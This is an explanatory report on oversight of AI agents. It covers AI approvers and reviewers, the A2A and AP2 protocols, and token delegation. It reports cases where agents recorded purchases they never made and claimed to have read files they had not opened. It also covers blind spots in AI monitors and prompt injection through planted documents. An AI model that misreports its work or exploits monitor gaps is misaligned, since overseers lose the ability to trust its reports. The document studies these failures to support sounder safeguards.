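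Newer agents seem harder to fool with forged documents. When a Fortune editor gave one called Vendo a fake letter on hotel stationery naming senior staff, it refused the editor's request. But when about 25 people were ordering at once, Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. A manager agent that relied on those records would have approved the next step based on false information.

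Luna, the lead agent in the San Francisco store, fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written the attendance policy itself and needed a reminder of it. In September, an SFGate article, summarised in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), described the store as short of customers and losing money fast. None of these accounts compares a business with and without a manager agent, so they don't show how much the manager adds.

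### Experiments on AI reviewers

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of a reviewer from the effects of other changes in the shop. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested AI reviewers in 900 sessions on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code and tutorials, that contained 150 planted errors in total. Two reviews by fresh copies of the same model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by a fresh copy and one by another company's model found 56.7%.

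Using a different model helped, but possibly just because it was a stronger reviewer. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model in the experiment, and it still missed over 40% of the errors. Song also discarded one set of same-model reviews because its origin was doubtful, and the remaining same-model records don't include the reviewers' raw output.

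Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed its own solutions and the other's, without running the code, and submitted either the original or a corrected version. Hidden tests decided which programs were correct:

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after | Repaired | Broken |
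|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |

GPT-5.5 repaired no more of Claude's ten faulty programs than Claude did, and it broke 13 that worked. Of GPT-5.5's 33 faulty programs, GPT-5.5 repaired 21 and Claude repaired 26. So a reviewer's ability can matter more than whether it is a different model, and reviewing its own work can still help a model. But these reviewers were rewriting programs, which is only loosely similar to approving or rejecting a discount.

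Other research explains why sharing a model is still a handicap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that an AI judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. Different models can share mistakes too. Song notes that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

AI judges also tend to favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every AI judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges ranked them, and hiding who wrote the answers barely reduced the gap. Some of this bias may be ordinary error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that researchers should count as self-preference only the part of this bias that exceeds what a different but equally capable judge would show.

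In *GAUGE* (2026), judges rated agents from their own model family 0.75 points higher on a seven-point scale than a judge from another company did, but still put the agents in almost the same order. The difference therefore matters little for ranking agents, but an approver usually judges a single request against a threshold, so an extra 0.75 points could change a rejection into an approval.

How a request reaches the reviewer can also affect the review. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that, across four sets of coding and tool-use tasks, AI monitors missed more risky or incorrect actions when the actions appeared as their own earlier turns in the conversation. Telling a monitor that the same model had taken the action did not have this effect by itself. Seymour's conversation was separate from Claudius's, so it probably avoided this bias while still sharing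 the model's gaps in knowledge.

### Should AI approval lower the rating?

One argument for counting an AI manager's approval is that agents can produce more than people can review. With only seven machines, Andon Labs found it unsustainable for people to read everything the agents produced, so it also used AI monitors. An AI approver also doesn't get tired, as Anthropic's test of auto mode showed.

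Human approval isn't very reliable either. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt. A prompt that better explained the consequences reduced this to 29, though approvals of legitimate requests also fell slightly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who reviewed actions one by one approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw in prompts.

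An AI approver is also easier to test. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing human approvers by slipping incorrect proposals into their queue and blocking those proposals before they take effect. A developer can run the same test on an AI thousands of times and repeat it after every update. These tests may overstate the AI's reliability because, as Khullar and colleagues point out, developers often test monitors on fixed examples instead of on the monitors' own actions. A standard set of bad requests also would not necessarily have included forged board minutes.

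Shared errors are the main argument against, and accountability is another. Seymour apologised for the onion contract, but it couldn't have paid a fine or lost its job. The companies would have had to answer for a contract that none of their staff had approved. An approver that nobody can hold responsible may also give the agent below it an excuse. When an employee objected that Claudius had no authority to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, Claudius replied that the hire would have needed the CEO's approval anyway.

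The evidence supports counting AI approval as a safety measure, but not as a reduction in an agent's autonomy from people. Adding Seymour, the AI manager, changed how many discounts the shop gave, but people did not decide on any more of them than before. If adding the manager had lowered the rating from L5 to L4, an organisation that requires stricter governance at higher levels could have relaxed human oversight by installing a second copy of the same model.

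*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* holds that if human approvals are a mere formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than its stated level. It is reasonable to object that a good AI approver should then presumably lower the level. But a person's approval can catch mistakes and also show that someone with authority over the shop accepted the action, and a careless click does neither properly. A good AI approver can only catch mistakes, though perhaps better than a person. This is a reason to let it handle routine requests, so that people see fewer and more important ones.

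A rating could therefore give the agent's level of autonomy from people and separately describe the AI check on it, including which model the approver runs on, where it gets its information and how many planted bad requests it catches. For discounts in Anthropic's shop, the rating would be L5, with an AI manager that ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, granted 89% of requests and had an unknown catch rate.

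## Buying through another company's agent: the A2A and AP2 protocols

The staff behind the vending machines could, given time, read every message between Seymour and Claudius. But when the booking subagent in the meeting example contacts the hotel, it deals with an agent whose company doesn't let outsiders inspect it. Two protocols, or shared rules for how programs exchange messages, cover such a purchase. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets an agent hand a task to another company's agent, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an agent prove that somebody authorised it to pay.

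### How an agent hires another

Google published A2A in 2025. The protocol reached version 1.0 in March 2026, and the project moved to an industry foundation in August (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026). In *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, Rijo (2026) counts only five of 22 AI firms as users.

The Agentic AI Foundation, A2A's new home, reduces the protocol to four objects:

- An **Agent Card** is a file stating who an agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how callers must log in.
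- A **task** is a unit of work with its own number, state and history.
- A **message** carries text, files, links or structured data between the two agents.
- An **artifact** is what the task produces, such as a booking confirmation.

Suppose the hotel's card lists "quote for meetings" and "take bookings". The booking subagent reads the card, logs in and asks for a room and lunch for twelve people. According to *Life of a Task*, a guide to the protocol, the hotel's agent can respond in two ways. For a quick question, such as whether there is parking, it can send a single message back. For a booking it would open a task, which the subagent can then follow from state to state:

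| State | What it means | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The hotel's agent has received the task | Work starts, or the agent rejects the task |
| Working | The hotel's agent is processing the task | Any of the states below |
| Input required | The hotel's agent needs more information | The task waits for an answer |
| Authentication required | The hotel's agent needs a login | The task waits for the login |
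| Completed | The task succeeded | Nothing; the task is over |
| Failed | The task ended with an error | Nothing; the task is over |
| Cancelled | The task stopped before it was finished | Nothing; the task is over |
| Rejected | The hotel's agent decided not to do it | Nothing; the task is over |

Google Cloud's *REST Resource* calls the two waiting states "interrupted" and the last four "terminal". Older guides use lowercase state names, such as "input-required", while version 1.0 uses capitals and a prefix.

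The subagent can cancel a task in progress, which gives the person's side a kind of veto. At level 6 of the 1978 scale, the operator has a set time to object, but here the subagent can cancel only until the hotel's agent finishes the task, which might take two seconds.

### Who answers the hotel's question

A person could enter the conversation in either of the two waiting states, but A2A sends the hotel's question to the program that called the hotel's agent. The developer of that program decides what the program does with the question.

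AG2, a toolkit for building agents, illustrates this. AG2's *Advanced* explains that when a remote agent asks for input, the toolkit runs a function in the calling program and sends back whatever the function returns. The sample function waits for a person to type an answer, so the example behaves like the forwarding chain. If a developer replaced it with a function that asks a language model, the example would behave like the self-approving chain, but the hotel's agent would receive the same kind of reply.

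The official definition of the input state refers to "user input", but the user may not be a person. A copy of A2A's early documentation on Glama defines the user as a human or a service, much as Feng and colleagues do.

A login request works the same way. The hotel might offer a lower rate to companies with an account and ask for the account's login halfway through the task. If the planning agent has the password stored, it can log in without telling the person.

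### What the caller cannot see

A2A treats the remote agent as opaque. The caller sees the agent's card, the task number and the states the task passes through, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. This is deliberate, because companies that compete or bargain with each other would be unlikely to connect their agents otherwise. A hotel, for example, doesn't want its customers' agents to see what it pays for the food it serves.

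Suppose three hotels accept the same request. The first has a clerk who reads it and types the replies. The second uses one language model to check the booking system and confirm. The third uses an agent that hires a caterer's agent, which hires a baker's agent. In all three cases, the booking subagent receives the status "working" and then "completed", with a confirmation attached.

Timing gives at most a hint of who or what handled a task. A confirmation that arrives in one second at three in the morning probably came from software, but a task that stays at "working" for six hours might be waiting for a clerk, a caterer's agent or a slow computer. Questions are also weak evidence. If the hotel's agent asks about allergies, the caterer's agent may have prompted the question, or the hotel's agent may always ask. If the hotel's agent doesn't ask, the caterer's agent may still have asked it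 and received a guess.

The subagent could simply ask whether a person will check the booking. It would get an answer it can't verify.

The states show how the hotel's agent behaves towards the booking subagent, and that behaviour can be rated on Feng and colleagues' scale. The hotel's agent looks like L3 if it stops to ask for preferences, L4 if it stops only for a yes before committing, and L5 if it goes straight to "completed". A competent human clerk who needs no clarification would also look like L5. The rating therefore describes the link as the caller experiences it, and ratings for the links behind the hotel's agent have to stay blank unless the hotel discloses them.

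### What a mandate contains

A hotel that gets an order from a program has a similar problem, because it can't tell whether a person wanted the order. Card payments normally depend on a person clicking "buy" on a website, which may never happen when an agent places the order.

AP2 replaces the click with a mandate, a signed record of what a person has authorised an agent to buy. Google launched it in September 2025, and the protocol can run as an extension of A2A. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* counted more than 60 supporting firms at launch. The current text, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles:

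- The shopping agent finds the goods and buys them. In the example this is the booking subagent.
- The merchant is the hotel.
- The credential provider holds the person's payment methods, as a digital wallet does.
- The merchant's payment processor handles the payment for the hotel.
- The trusted surface is the screen on which the person reads and approves the mandate.

The trusted surface must run on ordinary code, with no language model, because AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every language model in the purchase as a potential attacker, including the buyer's own. It does so on the assumption that nobody can prevent prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that an agent will read.

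There are two mandates, so that each company sees only what it needs:

| | Checkout Mandate | Payment Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| For one specific purchase ("closed") | The merchant's own signed offer, with items and prices | Payee, amount, payment method |
| For a purchase still to be found ("open") | Permitted merchants, acceptable items and quantities | Permitted payees and cards, highest and lowest amount, dates, repeat payments and a total budget |
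| Who checks it | The merchant | The credential provider, the card network and the payment processor |

According to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a related standard for online shopping, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds. Guides from 2025 describe three mandates, called intent, cart and payment. An open checkout mandate now does roughly the job of the intent mandate, and a closed one does roughly the job of the cart mandate.

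A hash, a short code calculated from the full text of the hotel's offer, links the two mandates. If the hotel changes the price by one euro, the hash no longer matches and the old mandate cannot be used for the new offer.

### Booking the hotel with the person present

Say the hotel offers a room and lunch for 3,600 euros, within the person's limit of 4,000. If the person is available, the purchase goes like this:

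1. The hotel signs its offer and sends it to the booking subagent.
2. The subagent chooses one of the person's cards and drafts both mandates.
3. The trusted surface shows the person the hotel, the items, the price and the card.
4. The person approves, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
5. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token, which stands in for the card number.
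6. The subagent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the hotel, which checks that they match its latest offer and charges the card.
7. The payment processor and the hotel return signed receipts.

The person decides whether to pay this price for this hotel, so the payment is at L4 with respect to them, or level 5 on the 1978 scale. The software made all the earlier choices, including which thirty hotels not to show them.

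The self-approving chain and the forwarding chain couldn't be distinguished by the levels of their links. Under AP2, the hotel can distinguish them by checking whether the person signed the final mandate, as in the forwarding chain, or the agent did, as in the self-approving chain.

AP2 allows two kinds of "person's signature". In one, an outside body such as a bank issues the person a digital credential, and the trusted surface signs with it. In the other, the company that supplies the agent collects the person's approval on its own screen and signs with its own key, so the hotel must rely on the company's claim that somebody gave approval. One company may also play all five roles, in which case the checks depend on its honesty and on how well it keeps its signing key away from its agent.

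### Booking the hotel with the person absent

Now suppose none of the hotels has a free room yet and the person is about to board a flight. They can sign open mandates before leaving. The agent must first repeat back its interpretation of what to buy, and the person must confirm it with a fingerprint or a similar method.

The person might approve three named hotels, one acceptable meeting package at each, a maximum of 4,000 euros and a deadline. These open mandates also contain the booking subagent's public key, so no other agent can use them. When a room comes free, the subagent picks a hotel and signs the closed mandates itself. It presents both sets of mandates, and the hotel and the credential provider check that the purchase stays within the limits.

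| | Person present | Person absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the person approves | One hotel, one package, 3,600 euros | Three hotels, three packages, up to 4,000 euros, a deadline |
| What the agents choose | Which offer to put in front of the person | The hotel, the package and the moment to buy |
| Who signs the final mandates | The trusted surface, for the person | The booking subagent |
| Level of the payment towards the person | L4 | L5, within the limits |

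A purchase made while the user is absent is level 7 on the 1978 scale if the agent reports it to the user. However, the receipts go to the agent and the payment companies, and AP2's documentation encourages notifying the user but does not strictly require it.

A hotel that is unsure whether its offer meets the limits in an open mandate can still return an error and ask the person to confirm, and the bank that issued the card can demand an extra check. The same mandate may therefore lead to L5 at one hotel and L4 at another, and the person can't know which beforehand.

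The limits look strict, but several details in version 0.2 leave room for trouble.

The maximum amount applies to each payment, so it doesn't stop the subagent from booking twice. If the subagent bought one package for 3,600 euros and another for 3,800, both payments would pass, for a total of 7,400. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate until it has a signed rejection of the first attempt. But this rule relies on the agent to obey it, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. The documentation suggests guarding the agent's key with ordinary code. Credential providers and card networks may also refuse overlapping payments, but they don't have to.

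If the person wants a room from one company and lunch from another, they need a separate pair of mandates for each seller, because the list of items can't be split between two checkouts. They might allow 2,800 euros for the room and 1,200 for lunch. AP2's limit on total spending only counts payments made under one mandate, so nothing enforces the 4,000-euro total across both sellers.

The documentation defines the maximum amount in cents, but its example gives 100.50 dollars, and the example for the total budget is also in dollars. A developer who picks the wrong unit could turn a limit of 4,000 euros into 40 or 400,000. A later version could easily correct this, but until then developers should test how the limit is interpreted before using it with real money.

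### When the hotel's agent hires a caterer

What the person signed bears on the lunch in different ways, depending on how the caterer gets paid.

If the hotel pays the caterer, the person's mandates don't include the caterer. The hotel signed an offer that includes lunch and has to deliver it. Its agent might use AP2 for its own order, but those mandates would come from somebody at the hotel and no hash would connect them to the person's, so neither set would cover both purchases.

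The hotel might raise its price from 3,600 to 3,900 euros before payment if the caterer turns out to be expensive. If the person is present, they have to approve the new price because the old mandate no longer matches it. If they are absent, the subagent can accept the new price because it is still below the maximum, and the person finds out later, if at all.

The caterer might also want the person to pay it directly, which requires a second checkout. If the person is present, they would see the caterer's name on the screen, probably for the first time. If the person is absent, the payment fails because the caterer isn't a permitted payee, and the subagent has to go back to the person. This is the only version in which the person is certain to notice the fourth link.

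A booking subagent might try to pass its mandate on so that the hotel's agent could order lunch on the person's behalf. The AP2 specification mentions this possibility but leaves it out of scope. The hotel's agent couldn't use the mandate anyway, because the mandate names one agent's key. AP2 therefore covers the person's own agent and the companies it pays, and any delegation past the first merchant happens without the person's signature. Separate proposals address how to pass permissions further down the chain.

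The people who run the planning agent face a smaller version of the same problem. AP2's documentation allows for a general agent that starts a specialised shopping agent, as the planning agent does. If both agents have access to the same key, the hotel can't tell which one signed.

### ChatGPT Wallet and the card networks

Most consumers won't encounter AP2 soon. In July 2026, Lumar, a company that checks whether websites are ready for agents, described the protocol as being in early pilots and found no verified production use by anyone other than its backers. Google had handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, that April.

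OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, already buy things. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a wallet that gives the agent a token instead of the card number and requires a security check for every purchase. OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and launched it in November for US Pro subscribers. The user still reviews the items, sees the total, chooses the card and approves with Face ID or a fingerprint (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

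That makes a Dot's payments L4 towards the user, as with AP2 when the person is present. The hotel's position differs, because businesses can accept the wallet with their existing systems and don't have to verify mandates. The user relies on existing card protections if something goes wrong, and on OpenAI to show the right items on the approval screen.

Requiring a fingerprint to approve each purchase is probably better than prompting for approval of each shell command. People buy things less often than a coding agent runs commands, and they understand a price. They could still start approving purchases without thinking if a Dot buys groceries every other day.

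A check tied to payments also misses some commitments. If a hotel takes a reservation without payment but charges for late cancellation, the agent might commit the person to 800 euros before any wallet is involved. Whether the agent asks the person first then depends on its other settings.

OpenAI expects users to delegate more of the purchase over time. If it drops the fingerprint check for purchases under some limit, those payments move from L4 to L5, even though the agent, card and shops stay the same. But Steele reports that some retailers have banned AI agents from their sites.

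The card networks have their own schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, lets a merchant verify which agent is calling. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, AP2 goes further by recording what was bought, by whom and under what conditions. A merchant might well want both, since a genuine agent can still exceed its instructions.

### Vague limits

A mandate with loose limits does little to constrain an agent. A developer guide from Botoi calls a mandate with a maximum of 10,000 and no list of permitted brands an "agent-shaped blank check". It contrasts this with a mandate capped at 200 for footwear from listed brands, and advises developers to set the tightest limits the product allows.

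Setting tight limits requires knowing what to buy. AP2 lists acceptable items by product code, so someone has to search for them before the person signs. A person who wants "a pleasant hotel near the station" and hasn't seen any hotels can't supply the codes. Limits are optional, so they can leave the list out, but then the agent decides which hotels count as pleasant and can spend up to 4,000 euros.

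In one of AP2's own examples, a user asks for two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage and for no more than 1,000 dollars. The price limit is easy to enforce, but no limit in version 0.2 can express "close to the main stage" unless the ticket seller has a separate code for each seating area and the user picks the right ones. The nut allergy is the same kind of instruction. The person may have mentioned it to the planning agent, but the hotel's software checks only the mandate.

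The designers let developers define new kinds of limit, provided they also define how a program should test them. A merchant whose software doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as failed, which stops the purchase. A merchant can also require the person to return if the request doesn't name a specific product. If an attacker misleads the agent, the limits still restrict the damage.

These answers limit spending well but do less to ensure that the agent buys what the person wanted. With a cap of 4,000 euros, a bad booking can still use up the entire budget. The person also reads a mandate that the shopping agent drafted, so if the agent misunderstood the request, the person has to notice the error on the screen, perhaps while hurrying to catch a flight.

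### Old consent

Someone who signs an open mandate may change their mind within days, for example because the meeting has moved or half the team has fallen ill. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and the sample mandates in the documentation last one hour.

An hour is long enough to book a room that is available now, but too short to wait for a room to come free or a price to drop, which seems to be what the absent mode is for. Elsewhere, the documentation describes mandates as long-lived and recommends that the shopping agent let users see and manage the active ones. If the user signed in a separate wallet app instead, the specification doesn't cover managing the mandates there.

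There is no good technical fix for this, because the software can't detect that the meeting has moved unless somebody tells it. A short deadline with a reminder to renew would at least replace one old decision with several newer ones, though it would also mean more prompts. The age of the permission seems worth recording in the rating, because "L5 under limits the person set ten minutes ago" and "L5 under limits from last spring" describe rather different amounts of control.

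### Disputes

If the person complains about the booking, the mandates and receipts show what each party saw and signed. AP2's designers say this evidence should help card networks decide who is responsible, but the specification does not cover the procedure for disputes or who bears the loss.

The evidence works well in the simplest disputes. If the hotel charges 4,300 euros on a mandate for 3,600, anybody can see the mismatch. If an agent books a fourth hotel that wasn't on the list, that hotel should have refused the mandate.

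Harder cases involve purchases that meet every limit and are still wrong. Suppose the subagent books a room that seats eight for a team of twelve. The hotel and the package were both listed, and the price was under 4,000 euros. The mandates prove that the person authorised the purchase, which helps the hotel. But the person's complaint is about the agent, and neither mandate includes their original request to the planning agent, which mentioned twelve people. To use that request as evidence, they have to get the conversation log from the company that supplied the agent, which may be the company they are complaining about.

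Evidence about the purchase itself can also be hard to collect. The credential provider keeps the Payment Mandate, which lists the amount and the payee but not the items. The shopping agent and the hotel hold the Checkout Mandate, which lists the items. A bank investigating the complaint has to ask the agent or the hotel for it, and version 0.2 doesn't yet provide a way to automate that request.

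## Passing permissions down a chain and reports back up

A purchase mandate covers a payment, but the agents in a chain may need other permissions. Suppose the caterer's agent asks for the guest list, which includes allergy notes and is stored on a file server at the person's company. The server has to grant or refuse access to a program that nobody at the company has heard of. Whether it should grant access depends on whom the program is acting for and how much of that person's access the program should have.

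### Who is acting for whom

A token is a piece of data that a program shows a service to prove what it is allowed to do. OAuth, a standard that lets an app read someone's calendar without learning their password, for example, uses tokens. RFC 8693, an OAuth extension published by the internet standards body IETF, lets a program exchange its token for a new one that suits the next service.

In the extension, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, distinguish impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the new token names only the person, so the file server can't tell the agent from the person. Under delegation, the token names a subject, the party it is about, and an actor, the party using it. Each time an actor passes the work on, the next token names the new actor and nests the old one inside it. After the four links of the meeting example, the caterer's agent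 could hold this:

```
subject: the person
actor:   the caterer's agent
         earlier actor: the hotel's agent
                        earlier actor: the booking subagent

earlier actor: the planning agent
```

When the server decides whether to grant access, it may consider only the token's own terms (such as its subject, scope and expiry) and the current actor. The earlier actors are "informational only", so the server considers the person and the caterer's agent but must ignore the three agents between them.

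Suppose the company has barred the hotel's agent from its files after a break-in at the hotel. The server refuses if that agent asks for the guest list. But it has no grounds to refuse if the hotel's agent gets the caterer's agent to ask instead, even though the token shows how the request arrived.

The company can still prevent this earlier, because a separate authorization server issues each new token and can refuse to issue one to the caterer's agent. A token can also name the parties that may become its next actor. The rule means the file server doesn't need a policy for every possible combination of agents, but it also means that all control over the middle of the chain depends on the token exchanges.

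The nested list looks like just what a rater needs, but it has several gaps:

- The person remains the subject at every link, so the log puts their name next to actions they may know nothing about.
- An actor can be a person or a program. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that the existing specifications have no consistent way to record which.
- An agent that exchanges its token twice may appear twice, so the number of names isn't always the number of links.
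- The standard has no rules for preserving and validating the path from one exchange to the next. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose six formats for this, some of which disclose the whole path and some only the current actor. Their proposal is still a draft.

The exchange also doesn't tie the new token closely to the old one, so if the person withdraws the planning agent's access, the caterer's token may keep working until it expires. Tokens in the standard's examples last between a minute and an hour, but developers can choose longer lifetimes.

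*HDP*, a protocol from April 2026, is meant to fill some of these gaps with a record that starts with the person's authorisation and to which each agent adds a signed entry. According to *HDP* (2026), the record is needed because an agent far down a chain has no standard way to verify that a human authorised its instructions, so it can't tell a real instruction from a planted one. The record shows which scope the person authorised at the start, but not that the person knew about the action at the end.

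### Attenuation

Attenuation means passing on fewer permissions than one holds, so that authority shrinks at each link. In the meeting example, access to the company's files might shrink like this:

| Holder | What it may do | Uses | Valid for | Further handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | Read and edit the meeting folder | 100 | 5 days | 3 |
| Booking subagent | Read the meeting folder | 20 | 1 day | 2 |
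| Hotel's agent | Read the guest list | 5 | 4 hours | 1 |
| Caterer's agent | Read the dietary notes in the guest list | 1 | 1 hour | 0 |

An attacker who takes over the caterer's agent can read some dietary notes once. If every agent had passed on the planning agent's token, the attacker could edit the whole folder for days.

The last three columns follow a rule in *AgentCap* (2026). If a parent token has a budget of *b* calls, an expiry time *e* and a remaining depth *d*, any token derived from it must satisfy:

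b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

The delegation depth must decrease at every handover, so the chain must end. *AgentCap* also requires the derived token to cover exactly the same action on the same resource, so narrowing access from a folder to one file, as in the table's second column, requires a more flexible kind of token.

One such token is the macaroon, to which any holder can add a restriction and from which no holder can remove one. Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, use it in a system of several agents. In their example, a user asks for the salary of the person who leads Project Phoenix, and three parties build the token for one part of the job:

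1. The company's central access server creates a token for request 123. It feeds a secret key and the text "rid=123" into a function called HMAC, which returns a short code.
2. The orchestrator adds "domain=Projects". It feeds the first code and this text into HMAC, and gets a second code.
3. A manager agent adds "op=read" in the same way, gets a third code, and passes it with the list of restrictions to a database agent.

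HMAC is easy to compute forwards and practically impossible to reverse. To remove "op=read", the database agent would need the second code, but it has only the third. If it misreads its task and tries to delete the project, the central server recomputes the codes from its secret key and rejects the request because the token allows only reading.

With token exchange, by contrast, an agent has to contact the central server at every link. According to the IETF's draft *Attenuating Agent Tokens* (2026), OAuth gives a token holder no way to derive a narrower token by itself, so developers must either exchange tokens at each link or trust every agent with the full token. Veski and colleagues found that adding restrictions locally was 30 times faster than exchanging tokens and used up to three times less bandwidth. However, the central server can't refuse a local handover, because it isn't notified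 until somebody uses the token.

Macaroons can only shrink the permissions in the first token, so something has to choose those permissions. In *CAPMAS*, a small language model compares the user's question with descriptions of everything the company's software can do and picks the closest matches. It found exactly the right set about 90% of the time in a system with over 3,100 possible operations. That is much better than giving agents all the user's permissions, but the user only asks a question and never approves the permissions chosen.

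#### What attenuation leaves open

The *AgentCap* rule compares each token with its parent but not with its siblings. Without a shared counter, uses can therefore multiply across subagents, as the separate 4,000-euro limits did.

A depth of zero also stops an agent from passing on its token, but not from passing on work. The caterer's agent can't share its access to the guest list, but it can hire a baker's agent and paste the dietary notes into the order. To prevent this, a designer has to remove the agent's tool for delegating, which they can do only for agents in their own system. The research system in *SearchSwarm* (2026) gives subagents the main agent's search tools but not the tool that starts subagents, much as Claude Code does in its third layer.

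Another question is whether an agent that may use a permission should also be free to grant it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest controlling this with "meta-permissions", because an agent may be competent to do a job but a poor judge of who else should do it. Under their proposal, the agent might have to consult a third party before passing on its access, though they don't specify whether that third party is a person.

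Many agents currently delegate without narrowing permissions at all. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) found that three popular agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, don't limit delegated permissions by default. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, has some protections but doesn't narrow permissions at each link in the chain.

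Dantuluri and Sundi also simulated attacks on a subagent in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. The attacker could take all 8,100 with a shared, unrestricted token, but only 1.5 on average with attenuated tokens. The ratio means little because they chose the size of the environment, but the average of 1.5 would stay about the same in a larger one. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind.

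### Six types of delegation

In *Overlaying Governance* (2026), Ibrahim and Li, of Huawei, treat a delegation as a contract with terms. They list six types:

| Type | Meaning | For example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The agent may do whatever the delegator may | The planning agent gets the person's whole account |
| Scoped | Only some actions or resources | Only the meeting folder |
| Conditional | Valid only while a condition holds | Only from the company's network |
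| Depth-bounded | At most *K* onward handovers | With *K* = 1, the booking subagent gets access but can't pass it on |
| Temporal | Valid only for a certain time | Until Friday |
| Group | Several parties have to authorise it | Two out of three managers agree |

The software that Ibrahim and Li built covers chains, scopes and conditions. They only sketch the depth limit, which needs a separate rule for each level up to *K*. They leave group approval to an outside check that runs before the system accepts the delegation. The group type requires several "principals" but doesn't guarantee human approval, because the paper uses that word for agents as well as users, so three AIs could form the group.

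Their system keeps a live map of who has delegated what to whom, and consults it at every request. An agent can open a file only if an unbroken series of valid delegations leads back to a user who may open it, and the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation that the file belongs to. If the user cancels the first delegation, every agent that depends on it loses access at the next check, without waiting for tokens to expire. The median check took under 7 milliseconds even with about 786,000 entries in the map. But one central system has to control all the agents, which is realistic within a company and much less so for a hotel's agent.

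Ibrahim and Li illustrate the benefit with a programmer, Alice, whose planning agent lets one agent read documents and another change code. A document contains a planted instruction to push the code to production. The instruction may mislead the reading agent, but that agent has no permission to touch the code. This blocks the direct attack. However, the planning agent issues the permissions, and if the reading agent's report leads it to treat the push as part of the job, it can authorise the coding agent to push the code. Every check would pass, because Alice delegated that power to the planning agent when she started.

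They also prove that whenever an agent gets access to something, some human had that access, and valid delegations connect that person to the agent. This rules out an agent that can do more than any person behind it. The theorem doesn't show whether the person chose the action or even knew of it.

### Why A cannot monitor C

Reports on the work also have to come back up the chain. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev and colleagues, discusses what happens to these reports when agent A delegates to agent B, and B delegates to agent C. In the meeting example, A could be the booking subagent, B the hotel's agent and C the caterer's agent.

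Several obstacles make it hard for A to monitor C directly. A's contract with B and B's contract with C give A no rights over C. The hotel may not want its customers to know which caterer it uses, since they might go to the caterer directly next time. The three agents may also use different monitoring systems, and C may be handling somebody else's private data. Even with full access, A would also have to supervise every agent further down the chain, and a supervisor can handle only a limited number, as the fan-out studies found for people.

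Tomašev and colleagues propose attestation instead. B monitors C and writes a short report, for example that a subtask is complete, scored 0.87 for quality and used 5 hours of computing time. B signs the report and sends it to A along with its own work. A then monitors how well B monitors C. If C has delegated work to an agent D, C monitors D and reports to B in the same way, and the signed reports pass up the chain.

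This works only if B can judge C's work, does so, and reports the result honestly. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) checked open-source tools in October 2026 and found that when an organisation verifies its agents' models and tools, the results stay inside that organisation. With those tools, A therefore cannot see even what model B runs on.

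*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* defines attestation more strictly, as a verifiable claim that the other party can use without trusting whoever issued it. B's report on C doesn't qualify, because the signature proves that B wrote "quality score 0.87" but A still has to trust B that the score is accurate.

### How far to believe B

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested how honestly agents report on their own work. They asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files, then compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. An agent got credit for a file if it had seen a single distinctive line of it.

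| Outcome | Runs, out of 1,140 |
|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 366 |
| It missed some files and admitted it | 152 |
| It missed some and didn't mention it | 213 |
| It missed some and claimed to have read everything | 409 |

A reader who assumed that a review was complete unless the report admitted a gap would have been right in 366 of 988 cases (37%). There were only five tasks, all demanding by design, so the rate for ordinary work may be much higher.

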